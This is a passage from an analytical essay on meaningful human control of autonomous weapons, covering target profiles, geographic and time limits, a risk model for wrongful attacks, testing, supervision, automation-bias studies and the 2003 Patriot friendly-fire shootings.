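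Freezing the software helps both the Article 36 reviewers and the commander, because nobody can assess an attack if its target may be redefined halfway through. Moyes would prohibit target profiles that change during use, but would let people swap one approved profile for another between missions. A state might reply that its reviewers had approved the weapon's capacity to learn, so later changes were not modifications. Moyes thinks this would defeat the purpose of the review, and that seems right, because the reviewers would have approved a weapon without knowing what it attacks.

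Frozen software can still be opaque. The ICRC distinguishes reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is how well people can foresee its performance in a particular situation. A frozen image recogniser might pass 99 tests in 100 without its engineers being able to explain the one failure. It may identify tanks by a feature that no human would connect with them, so testers do not know which harmless objects to try.

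The South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile can lock on to fixed targets without its operator in an emergency, using an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 images. Wood and colleagues calculate that this many frames would make a film just over nine hours long, and ask whether that is enough. The comparison is a little unfair, as they half concede, because well-chosen stills vary far more than consecutive film frames. Still, the number of images may reveal little, and a buyer would learn more from knowing which vehicles, seasons and kinds of camouflage the images covered. Those also change during a war, so the army has to choose between an outdated target profile and an update that may need a new review.

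### Phalanx and similar defences

Warships carry automatic guns because an anti-ship missile may leave the crew only seconds to respond. The American Phalanx, in service since 1980, is a 20-millimetre gun with its own radars. In automatic mode it finds and tracks an incoming object, assesses the threat, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed the target. In manual mode it recommends a target and a sailor fires.

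The designers and crews of the Phalanx, a ship's defensive gun, fix almost every variable in advance. Guns of this type classify targets mainly by speed and path, and on the open sea very little other than a missile heading for the ship matches on both. The gun stays on the ship and has a short range. Its magazine holds 1,550 rounds and it fires 3,000 or 4,500 a minute, according to General Dynamics' *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System* (2024), so it can fire for only about 20 to 30 seconds before it is empty. Crews usually switch such weapons to automatic for limited periods. They can also override the gun, although this may be of little use in the last seconds of a missile's approach. Defences around military bases work within similar limits, but rounds that miss can fall on people living nearby.

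Campaigners against autonomous weapons rarely criticise these guns. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, reports that Phalanx and its Dutch counterpart Goalkeeper have raised "far fewer legal and ethical" concerns than newer weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* describes older systems as largely defensive, often fixed in place beside their operators, and limited to fixed target profiles. Of these features, being defensive matters least, because the rules on attack apply to defence too. The others make it possible for a crew to know what the gun will hit.

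The acceptance should not extend automatically to the gun's other uses. General Dynamics also advertises it for use against helicopters and small, fast boats. Unlike a missile, which is military by nature, a speedboat may belong to a navy, a smuggler or a family on holiday. If a crew let the gun choose boats by itself, it would need a far better way to determine who is on board.

Now suppose the ship is moored in a harbour below an airport's approach path. An airliner flies much more slowly than most anti-ship missiles, so a profile with a high minimum speed should exclude it. But attack drones can be slow, and if the navy lowers the minimum speed to include them, light aircraft and helicopters may also match the profile. An aircraft that does not match is still at risk, because it may cross the line of fire while the gun is shooting at a real missile.

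A profile of what not to hit might work for that second danger. Moyes accepts that a ship's gun could stop firing when an aircraft's radar signature is about to cross its path, because aircraft appear on radar in only a few ways. Moyes accepts this only if the crew does not leave the gun on for longer or watch it less closely because of the feature. The crew could also block the gun from firing towards the approach path, or keep it in manual mode until a warning arrives. Both measures would reduce the ship's protection against a surprise attack, and the commander would have to weigh that against the risk to passengers overhead.

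## Limits on the surroundings: place, time and who is there

The crew of the ship moored below the approach path could also leave harbour before switching the gun to automatic. The target profile, the magazine and the range would stay the same, but on the open sea the danger to airline passengers would almost disappear. Such measures limit the weapon's surroundings instead of the weapon. Users either choose a place without civilians or keep civilians out. According to the ICRC, armed forces already use most autonomous weapons only under one of these two conditions, with mines the main exception.

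### Choosing an empty place

Civilians may be present even in the places usually cited as free of them, such as the open sea, deep water and closed military zones. Fishing fleets work hundreds of kilometres from land, and herders cross deserts that look empty on a map. A commander therefore needs evidence about whether civilians will be in the specific area when the weapon operates.

Boulanin and colleagues want the commander to consider how predictable the place is, which depends on its size, whether civilians are there and how much could change during the attack. It also matters whether the user can observe the place before and during the attack and keep people away, and what the enemy can do to interfere. A patch of ocean far from the shipping lanes is fairly predictable, but nobody can observe it after the patrol aircraft leaves. The edge of an air base is easy to watch and fence. A busy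 street in an enemy city is unpredictable, hard to observe, hard to keep people out of and open to enemy interference, so a weapon used there would need much tighter settings and a person supervising it.

The ICRC wants a treaty that would confine autonomous weapons to situations where neither civilians nor civilian objects are present. Even a village whose residents have fled would not normally qualify, because its houses, tractors and school usually remain civilian objects. On land, the rule would exclude almost everywhere people have settled. It would also outlaw the small drone that Nathan Wood imagines in an enemy command centre, even though in his example it kills fewer civilians than a bomb would. Anyone who accepts Wood's figures will find the rule too strict. Its advantage is that a commander can apply it before launch without estimating how often the drone will mistake a harmless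 object, such as a mop, for a rifle.

### Keeping civilians out

A navy or an air force can declare and enforce an exclusion zone for civilian ships or aircraft. On land, an army can put up barriers and use signs or loudspeakers to warn people not to enter. Boulanin and colleagues note that armed forces already use such measures with sea mines, anti-vehicle mines and autonomous air defences.

Enforcing a zone matters more than declaring it. A navy can publish the coordinates of a closed area, but only some ships receive such notices. A fishing boat without a radio will still sail in, and a patrol has to turn it back. Patrols also tell the commander who is inside.

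An army can fence and patrol only the ground it holds, so keeping people out is practical around a base or along a border, but much less so in an attack behind enemy lines. There the attacker can drop leaflets or broadcast a warning, but cannot fence the area or count the people who leave. Boulanin and colleagues expect that in populated areas users will struggle to keep civilians out and will need other controls as well. They add that even after a successful clearance, users must still make the legal judgements on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

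### Why a warning does not remove protection

Suppose an army announces that munitions will search for and attack military vehicles in a district from noon, and tells everyone to leave. At noon some people are still there. One woman is bedridden and her son is looking after her. A family has no fuel for its car, and a deaf farmer did not hear the loudspeaker. Others heard it but stayed because they thought the road was more dangerous.

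Civilians who remain after a warning are still protected, including those who chose to stay, because staying at home is not taking a direct part in the fighting. The law requires the attacker to give the warning as a precaution. It gives civilians a chance to leave but does not oblige them to go. If ignoring a warning cost people their protection, an attacker could make a whole town a lawful target by issuing one.

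A warning can still reduce the civilian harm that the attacker may reasonably expect, for example if aerial pictures show that 900 of the district's 1,000 residents have left. But the hundred who remain count in full, and the attacker cannot assume that they have left just because the deadline has passed.

Attackers also find it harder to give a useful warning about an autonomous weapon. A howitzer crew can tell the occupants of one building to get out by eight o'clock. The user of a searching munition does not know which vehicle it will hit or when, so the warning has to cover the whole area for the whole period, and people may have nowhere to go. The ICRC's view is that an attacker cannot cite the weapon as an excuse for giving no warning. The rules on precautions may require the attacker to use another weapon if doing so is feasible and would allow an effective warning.

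### The Super aEgis II

Relying on a well-chosen place is easiest to justify for a fixed gun that covers ground nobody may enter, such as the Super aEgis II. Its South Korean maker, DODAAM, finished developing it in 2010 with the Demilitarised Zone (DMZ) between the two Koreas in mind. The gun sits on a turret with a daylight camera, a heat camera and a laser rangefinder. According to SIPRI, it can detect a person 3 kilometres away by day and 2.2 kilometres away at night, and it can issue spoken questions and warnings. An operator can control every shot by entering a password and firing by hand, or let the gun fire by itself with or without a supervisor.

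The gun can reportedly sense explosives under a person's coat, and in 2017 DODAAM was said to be working on software to recognise friends and enemies by their uniforms. But like other sentry guns, it cannot distinguish a civilian from a soldier.

Some lawyers therefore conclude that leaving such a gun unsupervised would always be unlawful. Those who would allow it in the DMZ set two conditions, according to SIPRI. It must be reasonable to assume that no civilians will be present, and the circumstances must make the use of force proportionate. The gun's crew knows exactly which ground it covers, and few civilians have any reason to be there. On this argument, the gun does not need to recognise civilians because none will be present.

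But people do enter the DMZ. On 21 September 2026 a North Korean mine injured three South Korean soldiers near the Military Demarcation Line, which runs down the middle of the zone. They were clearing a route for a joint inspection with the United Nations Command, which oversees the armistice, according to UA.News' *South Korea plans to create border guard brigades*. An unsupervised gun that recognised only heat and movement could not tell the soldiers or the inspectors from infiltrators. The inspectors' safety would depend on somebody remembering to switch it off before every such visit.

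The South Korean army's chief of staff, General Kim Kyu-ha, wants to send robots and drones into the demilitarized zone instead of soldiers, which would leave fewer friendly people for a sentry gun to hit. But in The Korea Times' *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson* (2026), Kim also warns that a robot could cross the demarcation line by accident and set off an incident. A gun has a similar problem even though it stays in one place, because the zone is only about four kilometres wide and a gun on its southern edge could detect people well beyond the line. Its commander would have to restrict its fire to a smaller area than its cameras cover.

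A lost hiker in a forbidden zone is still a civilian, so a commander who judges people's status only by where they are repeats the mistake about warnings. OhmyNews' *DMZ 돌아다니는 '살인병기'... 미 언론 질문에 침묵한 한국*, a 2026 article in Korean, criticises this reasoning in the case of the older SGR-A1 sentry gun. It cites a 2008 report for the US Navy's research office, which stated that anyone who entered the DMZ automatically counted as an enemy. OhmyNews sees more danger in this simple rule than in how sophisticated the machine is.

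It is unclear whether either gun has ever stood in the DMZ. SIPRI says neither has, because the 1953 armistice prohibits weapons there. OhmyNews says the SGR-A1 was in place in 2010, and IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* mentions reported tests of the Super aEgis II.

DODAAM has also reportedly sold the Super aEgis II to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where it protects air bases and some critical infrastructure. The laws of war may not apply to a trespasser at such a site in peacetime. In *Defending the Boundary*, Brehm (2017) argues that outside the conduct of hostilities, human rights law requires a person to be actively engaged in every use of force. If so, unsupervised fire would be unlawful there, even in a fenced area with no one else in it.

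### How the risk grows with area and time

Few places are as closed as the DMZ, so most users have to accept that some civilians may be inside the box. How much that matters depends on the size of the box and how long the weapon stays active. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook (2019) uses time, geography and discernment to judge whether humans have meaningful control over a weapon. Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, thinks the phrase "meaningful human control" is useless without such detail. Boulanin and colleagues and the ICRC also warn that a larger area and a longer search make the outcome harder to foresee. None of them quantifies the effect, but a simple model shows how quickly it can grow.

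Imagine a munition that hunts military lorries in an area where civilian lorries also drive. All the numbers that follow are invented. Four quantities matter:

- r, the rate at which civilian lorries appear, per square kilometre per hour;
- A, the area of the box in square kilometres;
- T, the time in hours for which the munition can attack;
- p, the probability that it wrongly attacks any one civilian lorry that appears.

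The expected number of civilian lorries is r × A × T. The munition wrongly attacks a fraction p of them, so the expected number of wrongful attacks is rATp. To find the chance of at least one, we can divide the search into many very short moments. The chance of no wrongful attack in each moment is just below 1, and the chance of none in the whole search is the product of these chances. As the moments become shorter, that product approaches exp(−rATp), where exp(x) means 2.718… raised to the power x. The chance of at least one wrongful attack is therefore 1 − exp(−rATp).

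If r is 0.02, one civilian lorry an hour appears on average in every 50 square kilometres, and if p is 0.01, the weapon misjudges one such lorry in a hundred. A commander who draws a box five kilometres by five and allows half an hour should expect one civilian lorry in every four missions, and the chance of a wrongful attack is 0.25 per cent. With the same munition and traffic, if the box is 20 kilometres by 20 and the search lasts nine hours, 72 civilian lorries will appear on average, and the chance rises to about 51 per cent.

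The Israeli Harpy can search for radars for up to two and a half hours, according to Cook. The middle column of the table uses that time with the larger area.

| Invented example, r = 0.02 | 25 km² for half an hour | 400 km² for 2.5 hours | 400 km² for 9 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian lorries expected | 0.25 | 20 | 72 |
| Chance of a wrongful attack if p = 0.01 | 0.25% | 18% | 51% |
| Chance of a wrongful attack if p = 0.1 | 2.5% | 86% | 99.9% |
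| Error-free trials needed to keep the chance below 1% | about 75 | about 6,000 | about 21,500 |

The third row shows what happens if the munition performs ten times worse in the field than in tests, perhaps because the tests took place in dry weather and the lorries are now covered in mud. In the small box, the chance of a wrongful attack rises to 2.5 per cent, which is serious, though a wrongful attack remains unlikely. In the large box over nine hours, at least one wrongful attack is practically certain, and the expected number is about seven.

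Since the four quantities are multiplied together, cutting any one of them by the same proportion has the same effect on the result. If the commander could keep nine out of ten civilian lorries off the roads, the chance in the largest case would fall from 51 to about 7 per cent. To match the small box, the commander would have to keep out all but one lorry in 288.

For a sentry gun that cannot recognise civilians, p is close to 1 unless its warning turns people back. The risk to civilians then depends almost entirely on r. If an average of one civilian a year wanders in and does not respond to the warning, the gun will probably shoot somebody within the year.

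### How much testing a large box needs

The value of p has to come from tests. Suppose the testers show the munition 300 civilian lorries and it attacks none of them. They can then say, with 95 per cent confidence, only that p is no higher than about 0.01, because a munition with a p of 0.01 would still pass 300 trials in a row about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In general, if there are no errors in n independent trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on p is about 3/n.

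So 300 clean trials are just enough to support the figure of 0.01. To keep the chance of a wrongful attack below 1 per cent in the large box over nine hours, p could be no more than about 0.00014, or one error in 7,000 lorries. Supporting that would take about 21,500 clean trials, or roughly 34,000 trials if there were one mistake. For the small box, 75 clean trials would be enough.

The trials must also be independent and resemble the place where troops will use the weapon. Filming one lorry from 21,500 angles would not count as 21,500 independent trials. If a software update affected target recognition, the testers might have to start again. Simulation may be the only affordable way to run so many trials. The South Korean army is exploring digital replicas of battlefields to test robots and drones before it sends them to the border, The Korea Times reports. But a simulated trial is useful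 only as far as the simulated lorries, mud and fog resemble the real ones.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, civilian lorries appear at a steady rate. Real traffic varies, and a short search may coincide with heavy traffic. If r is five times as high on market mornings, the chance in the small box is about 1.2 per cent instead of 0.25 per cent.

A more dangerous assumption is that the errors are independent. Suppose that the munition makes no mistakes in clear weather, but that on one day in a hundred a certain kind of fog makes it misread every civilian lorry. Averaged over all days, p is still 0.01. In the large box, the chance of any wrongful attack on a given day falls from 51 per cent to 1 per cent, but on a foggy day the weapon attacks all 72 civilian lorries. Testers who ran their 300 trials in clear weather would have found no errors.

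That disaster also requires a weapon that can attack 72 times. The model has no cap on attacks, so it fits a reusable drone with plenty of ammunition or a large swarm better than a munition that destroys itself on its first strike. A single munition can make at most one wrongful attack, and it may find a lawful target first. If a reusable weapon in its place would attack an average of four military lorries over nine hours, the chance that the munition's one strike hits a civilian lorry drops to about 15 per cent.

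The model also assumes that the munition examines every civilian lorry in the box. A munition with a narrow camera will miss many of them, so the risk depends on the area it searches. If it can search only 30 square kilometres in an hour, enlarging the box adds little risk during that hour, but a longer search still adds risk.

A commander would have to correct for all of this before relying on a percentage. The model is more useful for comparing plans. If a box a quarter of the size would catch the same military convoy, the larger one seems unlikely to satisfy the duty to take feasible precautions.

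### Why no figure settles proportionality

The formula estimates how often the weapon will attack the wrong target, but proportionality is mainly about civilians harmed when it attacks a lawful one. A munition with p equal to zero could still harm civilians by striking a military lorry outside a full cinema.

The formula also counts a wrongful attack on a bus with forty passengers the same as one on an empty van. Adding the expected number of deaths would make the result more informative, but somebody would still have to judge whether those deaths were excessive in relation to the military advantage. Both the deaths and the advantage are hard to quantify, and Boulanin and colleagues report that many experts accept statistics as an aid to this judgement but not as a substitute for it. The 1 per cent limit used above for the trials also has no legal standing. A 1 per cent chance of a wrongful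 attack might be acceptable when the target is the enemy's last missile launcher but not when it is a single lorry.

The ICRC holds that users must make sure every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, so a low average risk across the box is not enough. Suppose the small box is nearly all farmland, but one military lorry is parked against the wall of a clinic. The average risk over the 25 square kilometres is low, yet a strike on that lorry could be clearly disproportionate. The commander has to cut the clinic and its surroundings out of the box or find another way to attack.

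### Limiting the damage without understanding the weapon

iPRAW cautioned in 2019 that limits in time and space may reduce the harm a weapon does without making the weapon itself more predictable. The two effects are easy to confuse because a commander who sets tight limits can foresee more of what will happen.

In the lorry example, suppose that nobody has tested the munition properly and that p could be anything from 0.001 to 0.1. In the large box over nine hours, the chance of a wrongful attack is then somewhere between 7 and 99.9 per cent, so the commander knows almost nothing about how likely one is. In the small box, it is between 0.025 and 2.5 per cent. Even if the munition attacked every civilian lorry it met, there would be a 78 per cent chance that it harmed none in the small box, because none would appear. By using the small box, the commander makes a wrongful attack much less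 likely but learns nothing about how the munition chooses its targets.

To learn that, people have to test the weapon, examine its software or build it more simply. A commander who lacks this knowledge cannot make up for it by shrinking the box. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to use a weapon whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain in the circumstances. Its example is a user who activates a weapon without knowing whether anything other than enemy military vehicles could trigger it. That user would be breaking the law even if the weapon searched for only half an hour.

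Another reason to limit attacks in space and time, according to Brehm, is that people can then notice when circumstances change and adjust. A small box makes this easier, but only if somebody is watching it and can still intervene.

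## What people must know and do before and during use

A commander who sets narrow limits for the weapon on the morning of an attack relies on work that other people finished months earlier. Engineers have measured the weapon's error rate, lawyers have decided where the army may use it, and instructors have taught its operators which objects it mistakes for tanks. If the engineers never tested it in fog, or tested it but didn't report the results, the commander will base the limits on a false assumption.

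*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* arranges this knowledge in sequence. People must first understand the weapon and the place where it will be used. They can then choose suitable settings and restrict the surroundings, which lets them predict what the weapon will do. That prediction gives others a basis for holding them accountable. The table applies this sequence to a munition that hunts air-defence radars.

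| Step | Who acts | What they must know | What record shows that they knew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and legal review | Engineers, independent testers, lawyers | What matches the target profile, how often the munition errs, which conditions nobody has tried | Test data and legal review for one named software version |
| Training | Instructors, commanders, operators | What the munition mistakes for a military radar, and how it fails | Results of assessed missions, and a certificate with an end date |
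| Planning | The commander's staff, with a legal adviser | What is in the area, and who may enter it during the search | Dated intelligence, a map of the box, the estimate of civilian harm |
| Activation | The commander with authority to launch | Whether the plan's assumptions still hold, and whether the settings match it | A signed and timed order, and the munition's log of its settings |
| Supervision, if any | An operator | What the munition is about to attack, and what is nearby | A recording of the screen and of every intervention |
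| Expiry or renewal | The same commander, or whoever has taken over | What has changed since the last permission | A log of when the search ended, or a new order citing new information |

Because a signature alone doesn't show what the person who signed had seen, an investigator needs to reconstruct it, for example whether the last aerial photograph was twenty minutes or two days old.

### Testing and training

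The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), organised at the University of Southern Denmark, collects advice from 49 people in technical, military, legal and political work on turning principles of human control into everyday military practice. It recommends testing systems with precise measurements in varied scenarios instead of a checklist, using independent audits, and treating manufacturers' claims with caution. It also recommends that operators and lawyers take part in testing alongside engineers, and that planners decide early how long troops may use a system before it is retested. The advice is based on the participants' experience, not on measurements of which practices prevent the most mistakes.

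Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study for the US Army War College, argues that the Pentagon has detailed rules for developing autonomous weapons but says too little about how to use them. Deveraux wants operators to earn a separate qualification, because troops should not have to learn on the job how an autonomous munition behaves, just as a mortar crew should not have to teach itself to fire rockets. Deveraux's model for it is the US Army's course for soldiers who direct fire from several services, which combines classroom work with assessed, simulated missions.

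Simulation can also change the speed of events. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) suggests slowing down simulations of very fast engagements so that commanders can examine each decision the software would make. For an underwater patrol lasting weeks, the simulation would run faster than real time, because people stop paying attention when almost nothing happens.

### Planning and activation

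Deveraux's checklist for planners covers flight paths, the areas where the weapon may attack, and how long it may operate without human contact. Staff would also narrow the permitted targets for each phase of an operation and explain why the situation calls for an autonomous weapon.

Authority to launch would depend on the weapon. A division or joint task force might control systems that fly deep into enemy territory, while a brigade or battalion could authorize the launch of less controversial ones. Deveraux warns against reserving every launch decision for the highest officials, because that would make a tactical tool too slow to use. A battalion commander may also know the ground better than a minister, but is more likely to be under fire when deciding.

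Australia described its own sequence of controls in 2019, which Devitt summarises. It runs from law, policy and design, through testing, legal review and training, to strategic guidance, the decision to deploy forces and the decision to use the weapon. Officials must keep an auditable record of their decisions. The AutoPractices Project similarly recommends logging the targeting process and collecting data during use, as flight recorders do on airliners. Deveraux wants a database of mishaps like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation safety, so that units can correct their training using one another's mistakes.

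### Permission that expires

If a commander lets the radar-hunting munition search for nine hours, a judgement made at dawn has to still be valid for a strike in the afternoon. The commander could instead authorise half an hour at a time, so that the munition stops searching unless someone renews the order. That person has to ask whether the reasons for the attack still hold.

An expiring permission also changes what happens if the supervisor sends nothing. The weapon stops when the permission runs out, whereas a weapon subject only to a veto would go ahead with the attack. An enemy who jams the link to a weapon with an expiring permission would therefore end its search early, as with any weapon that stops when it loses contact.

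Requiring the commander to renew permission does not reduce the risk if the commander agrees out of habit. In the earlier invented example of a munition hunting military lorries, 72 civilian lorries appeared in the large box over nine hours, and the chance of at least one wrongful attack was 51 per cent. Splitting the nine hours into 18 half-hour permissions leaves that chance unchanged if all are renewed automatically. Now suppose that 54 of the 72 lorries drive during six busy half-hours, and that a reconnaissance drone shows the commander the traffic. If the commander refuses permission for those six periods, only 18 lorries are at risk. The chance of at least one wrongful attack falls to about 16 per cent, and the munition loses a third of its search time.

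Each renewal of permission should depend on fresh information, including at least when somebody last saw the area and what they saw. Without a link to receive the new permission, the munition has to return and take off again.

As Deveraux reads the Pentagon's directive, a weapon that cannot finish its mission within its limits may not extend them itself. It must get new instructions from a person or, if it cannot, destroy itself or return to base. Deveraux considers this an extra burden on units with poor communications.

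### Advance control directives

Devitt proposes that whenever a weapon will act beyond human reach, commanders should set out their instructions in an "advance control directive". The idea comes from medicine, where patients can write an advance care directive saying which treatments they would accept if they became unable to decide.

The commander would work through possible events in simulation, together with lawyers, engineers, decision scientists and people with operational experience. For the radar munition, the directive would then describe:

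- the munition's range, sensors and weaknesses;
- the terrain and weather in which it works as expected;
- the missions and settings the commander authorises;
- the law and policy that apply;
- the commander's aims and how much risk the commander accepts;
- who answers for which functions, including those the manufacturer designed;
- safety procedures;
- what to do with a damaged munition;
- the records it must keep for a later review.

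The commander who prepares and signs the directive needs to know the weapon intimately. More senior officers need to understand its main decision points and limits, and would probably carry ultimate responsibility for its use. Devitt argues that any acceptable weapon ought to have such a directive, but does not argue that any particular weapon is acceptable. The proposal does not set legal limits, so even a very detailed directive could authorise a reckless box.

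Devitt concedes that the medical model has a poor record. Doctors have used advance care directives since the 1970s, but much of the evidence shows no link between them and better results for patients. Illnesses change quickly, and few conversations are deep enough to cover what eventually happens. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions they are able to plan for, and that there is no risk of a change of mind, as there is with a patient. This reply deals with only half of the problem, because battlefields, like illnesses, change unpredictably, and no document can prevent that.

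A patient also accepts risks to their own body, whereas a commander accepts them on behalf of strangers. Devitt considers a version of this objection and answers that commanders risk legal responsibility and lasting distress if the weapon causes wrongful harm. Those risks may make commanders careful, but they do not give the strangers a say in whether the weapon is used.

The medical comparison is more helpful on how to prepare a directive. Doctors and courts give more weight to a medical directive that follows several well-informed conversations than to one based on a single talk. Devitt similarly argues that commanders who receive only part of the relevant information cannot take full moral responsibility for what they sign.

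### What a supervisor needs

People could complete all these steps before launch and then leave the weapon unsupervised. An army can add a supervisor to the preset limits whether or not the law requires one. According to the ICRC, supervision works only if the operator is aware of the situation, has enough time to intervene, and has a communication link or physical controls to do so.

A remote operator depends on the screen for nearly all information. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Puscas (2022) warns that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that artificial intelligence makes both errors more likely. Displays that explain the software's reasoning can help, but they also give the operator more to take in. Software that keeps learning adds to the problem because the operator was trained on an earlier version.

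Links and displays can also deteriorate without stopping. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile, as The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that Navy investigators found key systems had been failing for weeks, and describes trouble with the data network that connects ships and aircraft. The attack was not autonomous, but a person supervising an autonomous weapon through the same equipment would have been just as badly informed.

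The ICRC treats supervision and the ability to switch a weapon off as absolute minimum requirements, but says even these are "no panacea". Operators may lose track of the situation or trust the machine too much. They may also feel less responsible for harm when a machine stands between them and the target, an effect researchers call a moral buffer.

### Experiments on automation bias

Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, explains that hurried supervision goes wrong because people under pressure fall back on fast, automatic thinking, which suppresses doubt and ignores missing evidence. An operator who sees a man firing a rifle may conclude that he is a fighter without looking around and noticing the wolf attacking his goats. Sharkey also cites an experiment by the engineer M. L. Cummings, in which people redirected Tomahawk missiles in flight. Those who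 only had to approve the computer's choice were significantly less accurate when the computer was wrong.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a much larger test with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds, each person classified ten partly or fully obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. They then usually received advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether its source had "extensive testing and training" or was still in development.

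People with the least background in artificial intelligence changed their answer after an algorithm's advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the algorithm. But the figures include cases where the advice was correct and people were right to change their answer, so they are not error rates.

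In May 2025 the researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compare the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on an algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. When only trials with wrong advice are counted, the estimated rates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill in the practice rounds.

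Military education may explain the gap, but the study cannot prove it. The civilians took the test three years earlier, and people who choose West Point may differ from others even before training.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is harder to trust. They say they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer, but their 516 cadet trials are close to the total expected from all the easier rounds with an algorithm (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524). Some of the supposed rejections may therefore come from cadets whose first answer was already right.

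Rejecting a machine's correct output can be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian.

The two experiments don't quite measure the job of supervising a boxed weapon. Participants sat through ten short rounds, without hours of boredom beforehand or any danger to themselves. Nothing happened unless they chose an answer, while a supervisor with a veto can cause a wrongful strike by doing nothing. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not test such errors of omission. Earlier research they cite suggests that people make more of these errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, so people may supervise a more reliable weapon less well.

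### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. It has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, according to an essay for the Washington think tank CNAS (2017) by a psychologist who first worked on the system in the late 1970s. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

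The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March, British time. The pilot and navigator died. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the official British inquiry, Patriot's computer had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, received no reply and fired in self-defence.

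They had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

On 2 April another Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a military investigation found that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The published summary did not explain the misidentification.

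The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the share of Patriot engagements that hit friendly aircraft at 18 per cent. This fits the count by the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, which credited Patriot with intercepting eight Iraqi missiles and possibly a ninth. If the ninth is included, two of eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft, or 18 per cent. MIT Technology Review reports that the panel described the operating procedure as "largely automatic", and SpaceNews reports that the panel wanted troops to play a greater part in choosing targets.

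Training had weakened the crews' ability to do so. Officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to follow everything else in the sky had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). A decade later, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, still found the training inadequate for complex engagements.

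Sharkey attributes both shootings to too little time to veto. The British findings do not quite fit that account, because the crew that shot down the Tornado launched the missile themselves. They approved the machine's mistake, which suggests that requiring a person to approve an attack is not much safer than letting a person veto it if that person has only a minute and little independent information.

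Most of the causes the British inquiry found also arose before that minute began. Programmers had based the missile profile on weapons from around the world, and the inquiry thought they should have made it much narrower, to match the weapons Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. One set of identification codes was missing. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. Planners had also sent aircraft home on routes that ignored the Patriot batteries. A narrower missile profile or a different route would have protected the Tornado however badly the operators judged.

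### Careful planning or a hurried veto

Defenders of the box can therefore argue that people should do their thinking early. Deveraux, like the Dutch councils with their wider loop, contends that the debate focuses too much on the last moments of a strike. Devitt makes the related point that training can speed up reflexes but not careful deliberation. A planning team with an afternoon can find the clinic on the map, telephone an aid agency and move the edge of the box, but an operator with ten seconds has no time to do any of this.

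Sharkey accepts much of the same psychology but draws the opposite conclusion, that if people need time to deliberate, they should have it before each specific attack, while they can see the current state of the target area. The disagreement is over whether careful thought about a predicted situation can replace knowledge of the actual one. It can nearly do so on an empty stretch of sea. In a town, the planning team may draw the box perfectly and still not know about an ambulance that arrives an hour later, which even a mediocre supervisor might spot.

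The lorry example gives a rough way to compare supervision with tighter limits. If a supervisor stops half of all wrongful attacks, the expected number falls by half, as it would if the commander halved the area or the time. In the large box over nine hours, the chance of at least one wrongful attack would drop from 51 to about 30 per cent. To make that box as safe as the small one, the supervisor would have to stop nearly every wrongful attack, and the experiments give no reason to expect anything close to that.

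An army can use both a small box and a supervisor, but commanders may use the supervisor to justify a larger box. If they double the area because somebody is watching, and that person catches half the mistakes, civilians are no safer than they were with the smaller box and no supervisor.

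## Does the law allow the judgement to be made before launch?

Defenders of the box have to show more than that early planning goes better than a hurried veto. They also need the law to accept a judgement that commanders make hours ahead, about a target they never see. Their case can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. The law binds the people who plan and decide upon an attack, not the weapon.
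2. Those people may judge distinction and proportionality in advance, for everything the box allows the weapon to do.
3. The facts they relied on stay true until the last strike.
4. The weapon stays within its limits.
5. So the attacks are lawful, and somebody answers for them.

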